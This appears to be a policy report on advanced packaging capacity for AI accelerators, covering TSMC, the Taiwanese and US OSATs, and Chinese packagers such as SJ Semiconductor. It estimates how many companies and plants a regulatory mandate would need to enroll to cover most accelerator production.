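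In September 2026 Amkor said that customer commitments for its Arizona campus had already exceeded the 33,000 square meters of cleanroom planned for the first phase. Amkor plans a second phase that would add 60,000 square meters and raise the planned investment to about $12 billion, with construction starting in late 2027 and finishing by the end of 2029. It warned that the campus may miss its timeline or cost targets. The floor space is also a poor guide to how many accelerators the campus could package, because the campus will do wafer bumping, probing and ordinary assembly too.

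The biggest gap in the public figures is Amkor's capacity in wafers per month. Its plans are well documented, but the DIGITIMES forecast indicates its current output only indirectly. A regulator could get this figure by asking Amkor, which is a US company.

### Powertech

Powertech, Taiwan's second-largest OSAT, offers a process called PiFO. It puts wiring layers above and below the chip, connects them with copper pillars, and assembles the packages on square glass panels. PiFO competes mainly with CoWoS-L, the version of TSMC's process that uses small silicon bridges.

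TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech* summarizes a report by Taiwan's Economic Daily News that several large US AI chip companies had placed orders with Powertech and that customers had taken most of its advanced capacity for 2026. The company planned to double capital spending to NT$40 billion that year. Unnamed industry sources said Powertech's PiFO packaging cost about 30% less than CoWoS-L and carried heat away better.

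Powertech has money and apparently customers, but the report names none of the chip companies and doesn't establish that Powertech is packaging accelerators in volume. Large orders for a new process can take a long time to ship. Powertech also packages and tests memory, including HBM, for the major manufacturers, which should help it handle the memory in an accelerator. It looks like a probable fourth supplier of complete packages, after TSMC, ASE and Amkor, but the evidence is thinner than for the other OSATs.

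### Intel and Samsung

Intel's EMIB differs most from CoWoS. TrendForce points out that it should cost less if yields are comparable, because it doesn't use a full-size interposer. EMIB-T, the version aimed at outside customers, adds vertical connections through the silicon bridge. Intel says it will support packages of more than 8 reticles in 2026 and more than 12 by 2028. TSMC is targeting more than 14 by 2029.

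On Intel's second-quarter 2026 earnings call, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said the company was working to bring EMIB-T to high volume in time for customers' 2027 products. TrendForce describes strong interest from designers of custom AI chips, and AsiaAI.FYI names Google and Amazon. TrendForce also cautions that nobody had fully validated EMIB-T's performance and reliability at scale. At the end of 2026, Intel is therefore about to become a large supplier, with the unusual advantage of making much of its product in the United States.

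EMIB might also spread beyond Intel. ASE is already working on it with customers, and Wu told investors that ASE could do the assembly if someone else supplied substrates with the bridges inside. The substrate maker would then face much of the difficulty.

Samsung's capacity is harder to estimate. It has an interposer process called I-Cube, and it is the only company discussed here that makes logic wafers, HBM and finished packages. TrendForce names SPIL, Amkor and Intel as gaining from TSMC's shortage, but not Samsung, so Samsung is probably taking little of the overflow. It may still package accelerators from its own foundry. Because Samsung could complete most of an accelerator in-house, a regulator should treat its capacity as unknown and ask for figures rather than assume it is small.

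UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, is a smaller candidate. Equipment suppliers say it is among the companies expanding CoWoS capacity, along with ASE and Amkor, according to Chen and Chen's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. UMC could supply interposers to other packagers without finishing any accelerators itself.

### From wafers to accelerators

A regulator needs to know how many accelerators these lines can make, and wafers per month is a poor guide. The wafer in question is the interposer wafer, and the number of packages it yields depends on the size of the interposer. A standard approximation gives the number of whole rectangles of area S that fit on a round wafer of diameter d:

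N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the interposer's area, and the second subtracts the pieces lost around the edge. This example uses a 300 mm wafer, a 2,700 mm² interposer and a 90% yield. TSMC's 2024 annual report gives the area of one reticle as about 830 mm², so this interposer is about 3.3 reticles, close to the largest TSMC had in production before it moved to 3.5 reticles in 2024.

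The first term is 26.2 and the second is 12.8, and subtracting them gives about 13 interposers per wafer. A line that processes 10,000 wafers per month handles 120,000 a year, so at 90% yield it makes 120,000 × 13 × 0.9, or about 1.4 million packages a year.

TSMC does not disclose how many packages it gets from a wafer, so there is no official figure to compare this with. As a rough check, a straight grid of square interposers, each 52 mm on a side, fits 16 on a wafer with a 3 mm unusable edge, compared with the formula's 13. The formula gives a slight underestimate at this size, and the error grows with larger interposers.

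| Interposer area | Per wafer, by formula | Per wafer, on a grid | Packages a year from 10,000 wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 mm² (3.3 reticles) | 13 | 16 | 1.4 to 1.7 million |
| 4,565 mm² (5.5 reticles) | 5 | 9 | 0.5 to 1.0 million |

All the yearly figures assume 90% yield and a line running at full capacity. TSMC's yields are higher, but a newcomer's might be much lower than 90%.

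Switching to the larger interposer cuts the number of packages per wafer by nearly half, even on the more generous grid count. TSMC's wafer capacity can therefore double while the number of accelerators it finishes hardly grows, though each accelerator is more powerful. At 14 reticles, a round wafer would hold only two or three interposers, which is a good reason for packagers to switch to square panels. ASE's 310 mm panel has 36% more area than a wafer but could hold 16 interposers of the 5.5-reticle size instead of nine. If a rule required packagers to report capacity in wafers, their reports would soon not be comparable. A better rule would require them to report the number of packages, along with the number of logic dies and HBM stacks in each.

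By the same formula, 20,000 to 25,000 wafers per month at ASE would amount to 2.8 to 3.5 million of the smaller packages a year. A line of 1,000 wafers per month, which would hardly show up in industry estimates, could finish about 140,000 a year, so even a small unenrolled packager could matter.

### How far production has spread

The table separates work done for TSMC from complete packaging sold to other customers.

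| Company | WoS for TSMC | CoW for TSMC | Complete packages for its own customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE and SPIL | Yes, for years | Small volumes, reportedly growing since August 2026 | Some of about $300 million in full-process revenue in 2026 |
| Amkor | Yes, for years | Possibly, under the Arizona agreement | Packages chips for Nvidia; volume of accelerators unclear |
| Powertech | None reported | None reported | Orders reported; volume unclear |
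| Intel | None reported | None reported | EMIB-T, with customers' products due in 2027 |
| Samsung | None reported | None reported | Offers I-Cube; volume unclear |

The wafer-on-substrate (WoS) step spread to other companies years ago, and the chip-on-wafer (CoW) step is spreading now, mostly under TSMC's control. The volume of complete CoWoS-class packaging done outside TSMC's lines is still small, and its growth in 2027 depends on lines that were starting up or still under construction in late 2026.

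If ASE reaches 20,000 to 25,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026 and TSMC reaches 130,000 to 140,000, ASE would have roughly an eighth to a sixth of their combined capacity. If Amkor has about as much as ASE, as the DIGITIMES forecast suggests, the two OSATs might together have around a quarter of the three companies' total. Their share of capacity for accelerators is probably lower, because some of the lines are for server CPUs and some of the wafers may already be counted in TSMC's total.

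Spending on new capacity is also concentrated. Taiwan's largest OSATs plan to spend US$14.6 billion, according to *AI packaging race heats up* (Wang, 2026). ASE's budget for 2026 alone equals more than 70% of that sum and is about eight times what Powertech planned to spend that year. The Douliu plant and the second phase in Arizona will give inspectors more sites to visit, but they belong to companies that already do this work.

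Outside China, production has spread from one company to a handful. TSMC, ASE and Amkor probably handle most accelerators today, and Intel should join them in 2027 if EMIB-T works at scale. All four are based in Taiwan or the United States. The shortage has given customers good reason to pay for more suppliers, but the lines are expensive and slow to qualify, which has so far kept the number small.

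## Chinese packagers and their advanced capacity

At least one Chinese company, SJ Semiconductor, makes CoWoS-class packages in volume. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are larger and offer similar processes, but there is much less public evidence that they use them to finish accelerators. Chinese sources usually call this work "2.5D packaging," meaning that the dies sit side by side on an interposer rather than on top of each other, as in "3D" packaging.

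Chinese packagers announced many new projects in 2026, usually stating the cost in yuan but not the planned output. They still have to build the plants, install the machines and convince customers that the packages are reliable, so the projects will add little to China's packaging capacity in 2026 or 2027.

### SJ Semiconductor

SMIC, China's leading foundry, and JCET founded SJ in 2014 in Jiangyin, Jiangsu province. SMIC sold its stake for about $400 million in 2021 but still works closely with SJ, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips*. SJ started with bumping, which adds tiny metal contacts to a finished wafer. It has mainland China's largest capacity for bumping 300 mm wafers, according to a broker's note, *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026). It now also does complete packaging. Customers send in wafers, and SJ buys the other materials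 and charges for the processing.

In 2024 SJ held about 85% of China's 2.5D packaging market and 8% of the world's, according to an EE Times China report cited in TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). DIGITIMES has named it alongside TSMC and Amkor as a company expanding CoWoS-type capacity. SJ gives the production stage of each process in its half-year report for 2026:

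| SJ process | How it connects the dies | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SmartPoser-Si | Silicon interposer of up to about 3 reticles | Large-scale production |
| SmartPoser-RDL | Interposer made of fine wiring layers | Small trial runs |
| SmartPoser-BD | Small silicon bridges | Full process verified |
| SmartPoser-3DIC-BP | Stacked dies joined by tiny solder bumps | Large-scale production |
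| SmartPoser-3DIC-HB | Stacked dies joined copper to copper | Full process verified |

SJ says its silicon interposer technology is not a generation behind the world's leaders, but its interposers are much smaller than TSMC's, which already reach 5.5 reticles in volume production. SJ finished developing a six-reticle bridge process in the first half of 2026 but has not reported volume production on its bridge platform.

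Multi-chip packaging brought in about 1.83 billion yuan ($270 million) in that half-year, or 53.66% of SJ's revenue of 3.41 billion yuan. In 2022, it was 5.3% of a much smaller total. The category includes stacked packages for phones and wearables, so CoWoS-class revenue is lower by an unknown amount. Still, the category's annual rate of about $540 million is well above the $300 million that ASE expected from full-process work in 2026, so SJ may currently do more full-process CoWoS-class packaging than ASE.

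However, this business has almost stopped growing. Its revenue rose just 2.6% from a year earlier, while SJ put newly installed machines worth hundreds of millions of yuan into use. Customers may not have approved some of the new lines yet, or prices may have fallen. SJ also mentions a tight supply of core materials for multi-chip packaging and lists limited advanced wafer capacity among the factors that affect demand, so its packaging lines could well be short of parts.

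In 2026, SJ began building two more plants, a 9.8 billion yuan project in Jiangyin on May 12 and a 10 billion yuan plant for 3D packaging in Shanghai's Lin-gang area on June 29. It has not given an opening date for either. Its share sale in April raised 4.78 billion yuan after costs, about a quarter of the two plants' combined cost. The company had planned to spend about 4 billion yuan of the proceeds on a 3D packaging project, according to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026).

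### JCET, Tongfu and Huatian

JCET calls its CoWoS-class process XDFOI. In January 2023, JCET said that XDFOI had entered stable volume production and that the company was shipping a multi-chip package of up to about 1,500 mm² to an international customer. The whole package is roughly 39 mm on a side, compared with 75 mm or more for SJ's largest. XDFOI evidently worked in production, but on a part that would be small for a data center accelerator. In April 2026, TrendForce reported that JCET was speeding up mass production of XDFOI for AI and high-performance computing. JCET has not disclosed any AI accelerator customers or its XDFOI capacity.

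JCET's newest plants will not change this soon. In June 2026 it opened a facility at its Chengdong site in Jiangyin. *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand* (Li, 2026) describes the facility's main markets as power modules and co-packaged optics, which builds optical links into the package. Both are used in AI data centers, but neither involves joining logic to HBM. JCET also opened a plant for car chips in Shanghai in March.

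JCET's second Shanghai plant, which will cost 7.8 billion yuan, is the project most relevant to accelerators. Shen (2026), in *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*, reports that the company expects to complete the first phase, including the equipment, in the second half of 2028. JCET has not disclosed the product mix or annual capacity, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion*. However, Bork, in *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage*, lists fine wiring layers, large multi-die packages and chiplets among the planned work. Customers will need time to qualify the new lines, so the plant seems unlikely to produce much before 2029.

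JCET could add capacity sooner at its existing sites. Bork reports that the company raised its 2026 investment budget by almost 18% to about 10 billion yuan and wants to win 2.5D orders that the leading foundries cannot take. JCET used more than 80% of its capacity in the first quarter, but that figure covers all kinds of packaging.

Tongfu has the best-known AI customer, AMD. In 2016, Tongfu bought 85% of AMD's packaging and test plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, and AMD kept the rest. Tongfu has gained experience with chiplets through this partnership. However, many AMD processors place chiplets directly on a substrate, with no interposer or HBM, so packaging them is not CoWoS-class work. Tongfu markets a 2.5D platform, VISionS, but has not disclosed the platform's output or said that it finishes AMD's AI accelerators, which rely on TSMC's packaging.

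In January 2026 Tongfu announced plans to raise 4.4 billion yuan to expand capacity in memory, car chips, wafer-level packaging, and computing and communications. TrendForce's *China’s OSATs Step Up* (2026) cites a Chinese report that the four projects mostly expand existing processes and may each take three years to build. The new capacity might therefore open around 2029, and little of the money may go to CoWoS-class lines.

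Huatian markets its 2.5D processes under the name eSinC. It is spending 3 billion yuan to expand its Nanjing site, including work on HBM packaging, according to Bork. The HBM work could matter for Chinese accelerators even if Huatian never joins the memory to a logic die, because Chinese designers need a domestic source of HBM. Huatian has not disclosed an opening date, AI accelerator customers or CoWoS-class output.

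| Company | Announced | Installed | Evidence of qualified output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ | Two plants costing 19.8 billion yuan, no opening dates | 2.5D and 3D lines in Jiangyin, size undisclosed | Large-scale 2.5D production |
| JCET | Shanghai plant, first phase due in late 2028 | XDFOI lines, size undisclosed | Multi-chip packages since 2023, accelerators unconfirmed |
| Tongfu | 4.4 billion yuan expansion, perhaps ready around 2029 | Large lines for AMD processors | Chiplet processors, CoWoS-class volume unconfirmed |
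| Huatian | 3 billion yuan expansion in Nanjing, no opening date | 2.5D lines, size undisclosed | No published volume |

### Smaller entrants

Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reports that China's push into advanced packaging now extends beyond its largest OSATs to specialist packaging houses and chiplet startups, and increasingly targets AI. But "advanced packaging" also covers compact packages for phones and sensors, so some of the 20 firms may not be possible sources of accelerators.

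Forehope, founded in 2017, had revenue of 3.6 billion yuan in 2024, mostly from products such as radio-frequency chips and packages for connected devices, according to *先进封装深度布局，受益AI+浪潮业绩扬帆起航* (Pan and Li, 2025). It now plans to spend 10.3 billion yuan over eight years on a site in Yuyao, near Ningbo. One of the site's four lines is for 2.5D packaging, but Bork lists the target markets as AI processors for edge devices, car chips and analog chips. Once that line is built, a customer could still ask Forehope to package a data center part on it.

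A subsidiary of Hefei-based Union Semiconductor looks more relevant, because in July it started a project in Shanghai, costing at least 7.5 billion yuan, aimed at AI servers and high-performance computing. Xinde Semiconductor, founded in Nanjing in 2020, says it can already mass-produce 2.5D and 3D packages, but it made a loss in 2024 on revenue of only 827 million yuan from all its products.

Chinese companies announced nearly ten advanced packaging projects worth almost 40 billion yuan between May and July 2026, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026). That total would be of little use to a regulator trying to estimate accelerator output. It includes 4 billion yuan for a plant that will mostly package car and power chips. It is also incomplete, since the six projects for which Bork gives costs add up to 33.6 billion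 yuan, and SJ's two new plants bring the sum to more than 53 billion.

### How many wafers and accelerators?

Chinese packagers do not publish their CoWoS-class capacity in wafers per month. The closest public figure is from a 2024 announcement by Jiangyin's high-tech zone, which said two planned SJ projects would process 16,000 wafers per month for multi-chip packages at full output, along with 80,000 wafers for bumping (cited in Chen Rongfang and Chen Yuxi, 2025, *半导体材料跟踪点评*). SJ has not said how much of this capacity it has installed. The term used for the 16,000 wafers can also include stacked packages for phones.

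Market shares offer another way to estimate capacity. DIGITIMES forecast in mid-2025 that world capacity for CoWoS and similar processes would grow 48% in 2026 to 1.313 million wafers per year, which implies about 887,000 in 2025. TSMC's capacity was nearly doubling each year, so the world total in 2024 was probably around half the 2025 figure, or 37,000 wafers per month. SJ's 8% share would be about 3,000 wafers per month. If SJ had 85% of the Chinese market, all of China would have had about 3,500.

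SJ's revenue in the first half of 2026 was running about 45% above its 2024 level, and multi-chip packaging probably grew faster than the rest of its business. Multiplying the 2024 estimate by 1.5 to 2 gives roughly 5,000 to 7,000 wafers per month in 2026. The estimate assumes that shares of revenue match shares of wafers, so it is too low if Chinese packagers charge less than TSMC.

A simpler estimate assumes that China kept its 2024 share, about 9.4% of the world total, and applies it to the 2026 forecast, which gives around 10,000 wafers per month. The forecast has turned out too low, because it put TSMC at only 88,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, and this biases the estimate downward. However, SJ's slow growth suggests that China's share has fallen, which would bias the estimate upward.

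SJ's revenue seems too low for a current output of 16,000 wafers per month. At that volume, $540 million a year would be only about $2,800 per wafer. By the formula applied earlier to TSMC's wafers, a wafer holds 15 three-reticle interposers, so SJ would receive less than $200 per interposer and would have to buy materials out of that. At 6,000 wafers per month, it would receive about $7,500 per wafer, a more plausible price for complete packages.

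The next table converts these estimates into packages, assuming an 80% yield and lines running at full capacity. SmartPoser-Si offers interposers of up to about three reticles. The two-reticle column reflects an SJ research project, now in trial production, to make its process for interposers up to that size mature enough for volume production.

| Wafers per month | Basis | Packages a year at 3 reticles | Packages a year at 2 reticles |
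|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Low estimate from 2024 share and revenue growth | 0.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 7,000 | High estimate from 2024 share and revenue growth | 1.0 million | 1.7 million |
| 10,000 | China keeps its 2024 share | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 16,000 | SJ's plan at full output | 2.3 million | 4.0 million |

An estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 wafers per month seems reasonable for China's working capacity in 2026. That is about 4% to 7% of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of that year, but it could still be enough for around a million packages a year. The number of accelerators would be lower if some designs use two modules, if the lines also handle other chips, or if there are too few logic dies and HBM stacks to keep the lines full.

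### Who packages Huawei's Ascend?

SJ probably packages at least some of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, but neither company has confirmed it. SJ disclosed in its April 2026 listing announcement that its largest customer accounted for 74.40% of revenue in the first half of 2025, up from 40.56% in 2022. The five largest together accounted for 90.87%. SJ describes them as well-known companies but does not name them.

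The largest customer must have bought more than half of SJ's multi-chip packaging. Multi-chip packaging was about 56% of SJ's revenue in that period, and everything else was about 44%. Even if the largest customer had bought all of that 44%, it would still have spent another 30% of SJ's revenue on multi-chip packaging. Huawei fits well, because it designs both phone processors and AI accelerators in large numbers and has few places to take them outside China. Identifying Huawei as the customer is an inference from size and need, and a regulator would want shipping records or a teardown (opening up a finished part) to confirm it.

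Two other Chinese accelerator designers, Hygon and MetaX, bought shares in SJ's 2026 listing as strategic investors, MetaX through a subsidiary. Shanghai's rules open such placements to large companies that have, or hope to have, a strategic partnership with the issuer. The purchases suggest a business relationship, but they don't prove that SJ packages the investors' chips.

| Designer | Likely packager | How certain |
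|---|---|---|
| Huawei | SJ | Probable for Ascend, neither company confirms it |
| Hygon and MetaX | SJ | Possible, based on their investment |
| Cambricon, Moore Threads and others | Unknown, though SJ's market share makes it a strong candidate | Low |
| AMD | Tongfu | Confirmed for processors, not for AI accelerators |

SJ dominates the Chinese market, so several designers probably use it. SJ expects Chinese designers to favor local packagers as they try to secure their supply chains. A second source would also help secure those supply chains, so JCET and Tongfu may already be packaging some Chinese accelerators without disclosing it.

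### Ownership and location

The government of the country where a plant is located can normally send inspectors, even if a Chinese packager owns the plant. A different government may have power over the parent company or over something the plant needs.

| Ownership and location | Examples | Who can inspect directly | Who else has influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, in China | SJ and JCET in Jiangyin, Tongfu in Nantong, Huatian in Nanjing | China | The US and its allies, through tools, materials and foreign customers |
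| Chinese-owned, abroad | Tongfu's venture with AMD in Penang, JCET in South Korea and Singapore, Huatian's Unisem in Ipoh | Malaysia, South Korea or Singapore | China, through the parent, and the US, through tools and customers |
| Foreign-owned, in China | Amkor in Shanghai, SPIL in Suzhou, Intel in Chengdu | China | The parent's home government |

Chinese-owned plants in China are the hardest for an outside regulator to reach. US export control officers can visit a plant in China only by arrangement with the Chinese Commerce Ministry. SJ is legally a Cayman Islands company and has no controlling shareholder (the largest, a state-backed fund from Wuxi, holds about 11%), but this gives foreign governments little leverage over it. SJ keeps only 0.02% of its assets abroad, about 4.5 million yuan in cash, so a foreign court could seize very little.

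Packaging mandates would be easier to enforce at Chinese-owned plants abroad than at plants in China. JCET acquired its South Korean and Singaporean operations when it bought the Singapore packager STATS ChipPAC in 2015. Huatian took control of Unisem, a Malaysian packager, in 2019. The host governments can demand records and send inspectors, but they may hesitate to risk losing investment by enforcing a rule designed in the US. The Chinese government could also order the parent company not to cooperate.

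Penang is the most promising of these sites for a mandate. AMD is a shareholder in the plant and its main customer, so the US government could require AMD to write reporting duties into its contracts. The same contracts could cover the venture's Suzhou plant, but Chinese authorities could stop outside inspectors from checking the reports there. No owner has announced volume CoWoS-class production at any of the Chinese-owned plants abroad, though any of these plants might add it. Forehope plans a plant in Malaysia too, but TrendForce describes its products as packages for connected devices and power modules.

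The US could order Amkor or Intel to keep records at their plants in China, and Taiwan could order ASE to do the same at the plants of its subsidiary SPIL. Inspectors would need Chinese consent to check those records on site, and China restricts companies from giving foreign enforcement agencies data stored in the country. These plants are not known to run CoWoS-class lines. Their ownership can also change quickly. In 2021 ASE sold four plants in China to a Chinese investment firm, and the machines and most of the staff stayed. Under a mandate, regulators would need to record plants as well as companies, and check again after every sale.

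### Tools, substrates and materials

Chinese packagers still depend on foreign suppliers, though less than Chinese foundries do at the leading edge. Packaging does not need the most advanced lithography machines. But according to SJ's listing announcement, its lines use a lot of wafer fabrication equipment, and its processes include deposition, polishing and silicon etching. Chinese toolmakers are relatively strong in some of these areas and weaker in precise bonding and high-end testing.

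| Need | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition and plating tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, AMEC and ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary, probably the strongest area |
| Grinding and dicing machines | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | SJ is running Chinese machines in trial production |
| Precision bonders | Besi, ASMPT, Hanmi | Fewer proven suppliers, though Piotech makes tools for copper-to-copper bonding |
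| High-end testers | Advantest, Teradyne | Stronger for simple chips than for large AI processors |
| Large substrates and insulating film | Ibiden and Unimicron for substrates, Ajinomoto for film | Shennan Circuits and Fastprint make substrates, but foreign film is hard to replace |

SJ's half-year report has the best public evidence on how far Chinese equipment and materials have replaced foreign ones. By mid-2026, Chinese machines for grinding and dicing chiplet packages had reached trial production, as had Chinese materials for silicon-interposer packages. The company was still testing the grinding and dicing materials, as well as a broader set of replacements for foreign equipment and materials. SJ has budgeted 80 million yuan for this work, about 3.5% of its total budget for current research projects. That is enough to try out other companies' tools but not to develop a new bonder.

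Trial production on some machines falls far short of a fully Chinese line. SJ doesn't disclose what share of its equipment or materials is Chinese, and the public projects don't show a domestic replacement for the precision bonders used in 2.5D packaging. SJ warns investors that its supply could suffer if vendors cannot keep getting US export licenses and local substitutes arrive late. It has been on the US Entity List, which triggers the license requirement, since December 2020. Its revenue still quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, so it has obtained most of what it needed through licenses, non-US suppliers or Chinese substitutes.

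A cutoff of foreign tools would hurt new plants first, because an installed bonder can run for years if the packager can get spare parts and service. But a packager uses up materials with every batch. SJ does not say which core materials are in short supply, but large substrates and the film inside them are plausible candidates. Without enough of these, installed machines would stand idle.

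## How many packagers a mandate would have to enroll

The number depends mostly on which packages the rule covers. A rule covering accelerators that use CoWoS-class packaging would have to enroll about six companies outside China, or eight counting SJ and JCET. A rule covering everything OSATs package would have to enroll more than a hundred companies with about 600 plants. Most of the figures below are estimates.

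| Packages covered | Companies without Chinese firms | Companies with Chinese firms | Plants without Chinese firms | Plants with Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-class | 6 | 8 | 18 to 24 | 20 to 28 |
| Any advanced logic | 24 | 31 to 44 | 115 to 130 | 170 |
| Everything OSATs package | 80 to 150 | 120 to 200 | 410 to 460 | 610 |

The number of plants matters as much as the number of companies, because inspectors visit plants, and each plant needs its own records system, key storage or extra machines. If a team of inspectors needs two weeks per plant, including paperwork, it can cover about 25 plants a year. One team could handle nearly all the CoWoS-class plants, but the 170 advanced-logic plants would need seven teams, and the 610 OSAT plants would need about 25 teams.

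### CoWoS-class packagers

TSMC, ASE and Amkor already do this work in volume, and so does SJ in China. Four other companies are borderline.

| Company | Status in late 2026 | Plants to check |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | In volume | 10 |
| ASE, including SPIL | In volume | 3 to 6 |
| Amkor | In volume | 1 to 2 |
| Intel | In volume for its own chips, customers' products due in 2027 | 2 to 3 |
| Samsung | Offers the process, volume unknown | 1 to 2 |
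| Powertech | Orders reported, volume unknown | 1 |
| SJ | In volume | 1 to 2 |
| JCET | In volume for smaller packages, accelerators unconfirmed | 1 to 2 |

The count of ten plants for TSMC covers all its advanced packaging plants, some of which may do no CoWoS work. The other plant counts are rough estimates based on each company's known sites.

Enrolling the borderline companies now makes sense. The case is strongest for Intel, which could start shipping customers' accelerators between two reviews of the list. TrendForce notes reports that the yield of EMIB-T, Intel's packaging technology, has improved significantly. Enrolling Samsung may be the only way to learn how much it packages. Powertech and JCET have working processes and a commercial reason to use them for AI chips.

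UMC can stay off the list as long as it only makes interposers, since an interposer without dies is not an accelerator. Tongfu and Huatian offer suitable processes but have not disclosed any volume, so a regulator should watch them and add them when they begin joining logic to HBM.

### Packagers of any advanced logic

Many more companies can mount a large processor on a substrate without an interposer. The best official starting point for counting them is the US list of approved OSATs, the companies from which the Commerce Department accepts transistor counts. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists 24 companies, none of them Chinese. The table sorts them by main business.

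| Main business | Companies on the US list |
|---|---|
| Foundries | GlobalFoundries, TSMC, UMC |
| Chipmakers | IBM, Intel, Samsung |
| General packaging | Amkor, ASE, HT Micron, Nepes, Powertech, QP Technologies, SFA Semicon |
| Mostly testing | Ardentec, Doosan Tesna, Giga Solution, KESM, Micro Silicon Electronics, Sigurd |
| Bumping, display chips, substrates or optics | Fabrinet, LB Semicon, Raytek, Shinko, Steco |

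Only about a dozen of these companies appear able to package a large processor. They are the foundries, the chipmakers and the general packagers except HT Micron, which works mainly on memory. The test specialists would matter for a rule that requires chips to be activated at final test, but they could not supply a count of dies from their own assembly records.

The list also has gaps, because companies have to apply to join it. King Yuan Electronics, a large Taiwanese test company that works on Nvidia's chips, was not on the June 2025 version. A regulator that wanted to activate every accelerator at final test would have to add King Yuan.

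Adding the seven Chinese firms discussed above (SJ, JCET, Tongfu, Huatian, Forehope, Xinde and Union Semiconductor's subsidiary) brings the total to 31. Adding instead all 20 of the Chinese OSATs that Li describes as moving into advanced packaging brings it to 44. The number that could package a data center processor soon is probably closer to 31.

### Every OSAT

The industry association SEMI and the research firm TechSearch International publish a database of assembly and test plants. The 2026 edition covers more than 820 plants, up from 750 a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026). More than 170 of them list AI and high-performance computing among their markets, and the opening table uses that figure as its plant count for advanced logic. It probably overstates how many plants a mandate would have to cover, since it can include plants that only run tests or package supporting chips.

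The 820 plants belong to chipmakers as well as OSATs. SEMI's *New edition of database tracks 33% more facilities* splits an earlier total of 670 into 500 OSAT plants and 170 chipmaker plants. If the proportions have held, OSATs now run about 610 plants. If each company runs three to five, there would be 120 to 200 companies, which is plausible given that Taiwan alone has 24 listed packaging and test firms.

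SEMI's announcement does not break the plants down by the owner's nationality, so the estimates that exclude Chinese firms assume that Chinese companies own a quarter to a third of the plants. A regulator could replace this guess with a count by buying SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database, 2026 Edition* (2026), which lists each plant's owner, location, operating status and packaging methods, including whether it works with silicon interposers. A single-user copy costs $11,000 for nonmembers.

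A rule for OSATs alone would bind 610 plants and still miss TSMC. The US list avoids this problem by including foundries and chipmakers.

### How much output each company adds

TSMC packages far more accelerators than any other company. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that shipments will rise 64.5% in 2027 to 25.95 million. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of them, which would leave about 3.7 million for other packagers.

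TSMC's competitors appear to have a larger share of packaging capacity than of finished AI accelerators. *Tech Forum 2025*, a release about DIGITIMES's research, projected that companies other than TSMC would have 31% of CoWoS-class capacity by the end of 2026, up from 26% in late 2024. Yet DIGITIMES estimated that only about 8% of the high-end accelerators shipped in 2025 would use "CoWoS-like" packaging, its term for TSMC's competitors' processes. Some of the competitors' lines probably package network chips and server processors, and others may be running below capacity. Coverage estimates should therefore be based on finished accelerators rather than wafers per month.

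TSMC's competitors are growing quickly from a small base. DIGITIMES put total 2025 shipments at just over 10 million accelerators, so an 8% share would be about 800,000. If both forecasts are right, the competitors' output will more than quadruple in two years.

The Chinese share is the main uncertainty. In 2025, dies from SMIC's N+2 process, which Huawei uses, were expected to go into 3.2% of high-end accelerators. If SJ completed its planned capacity of 16,000 wafers per month, it could make about 2.3 million three-reticle packages a year, or 9% of the 2027 forecast. A range of 3% to 9% seems reasonable, and shortages of logic dies and HBM make the lower half more likely.

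The next table adds companies roughly in order of size, with the Chinese firms last. It assumes that ASE and Amkor package between 50% and 90% of the accelerators that neither TSMC nor Chinese firms package, and that SJ keeps its 85% share of the Chinese market.

| Companies enrolled | Share of 2027 accelerators covered |
|---|---|
| TSMC | 86% |
| TSMC, ASE and Amkor | 88% to 96% |
| The same three plus Intel, Samsung and Powertech | 91% to 97% |
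| The same six plus SJ | About 99% |
| All of these plus JCET and other Chinese firms | Nearly 100% |

If China's share is near the top of the range, SJ will package more accelerators than ASE or Amkor, so enrolling it would add more coverage than enrolling any other company except TSMC. But SJ is also one of the hardest companies to enroll.

TSMC's 86% share is a forecast, but an error in it would hardly affect the total for the six non-Chinese companies. If Google moved a quarter of its 8 million accelerators from TSMC to Intel, nearly 8% of world output would change packagers, but a mandate that already included Intel would lose no coverage. The six companies' total depends almost entirely on how many accelerators Chinese firms package.

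These percentages are shares of accelerators, not of computing power. Most Chinese accelerators are less powerful than Nvidia's best, so the six companies' share of new computing power should be higher than their share of accelerators.

TSMC's share also includes modules that it sends to ASE, SPIL or Amkor for WoS. If the mandate binds only the last company to work on the package, enrolling TSMC alone would cover less than 86%. The mandate should therefore enroll ASE and Amkor from the start, even though they add only a few percentage points in the table.

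### Accelerators that need no interposer

A rule limited to CoWoS-class packaging would miss some capable AI chips. Designers use HBM because it moves data very quickly, but not every task needs that speed. When a model processes a long prompt, it does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, so cheaper memory is fast enough. Nvidia designed its CPX processor for this job, using GDDR, the memory in gaming cards, instead of HBM. DIGITIMES's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) lists GPUs of this type among the fastest-growing groups of data center AI chips.

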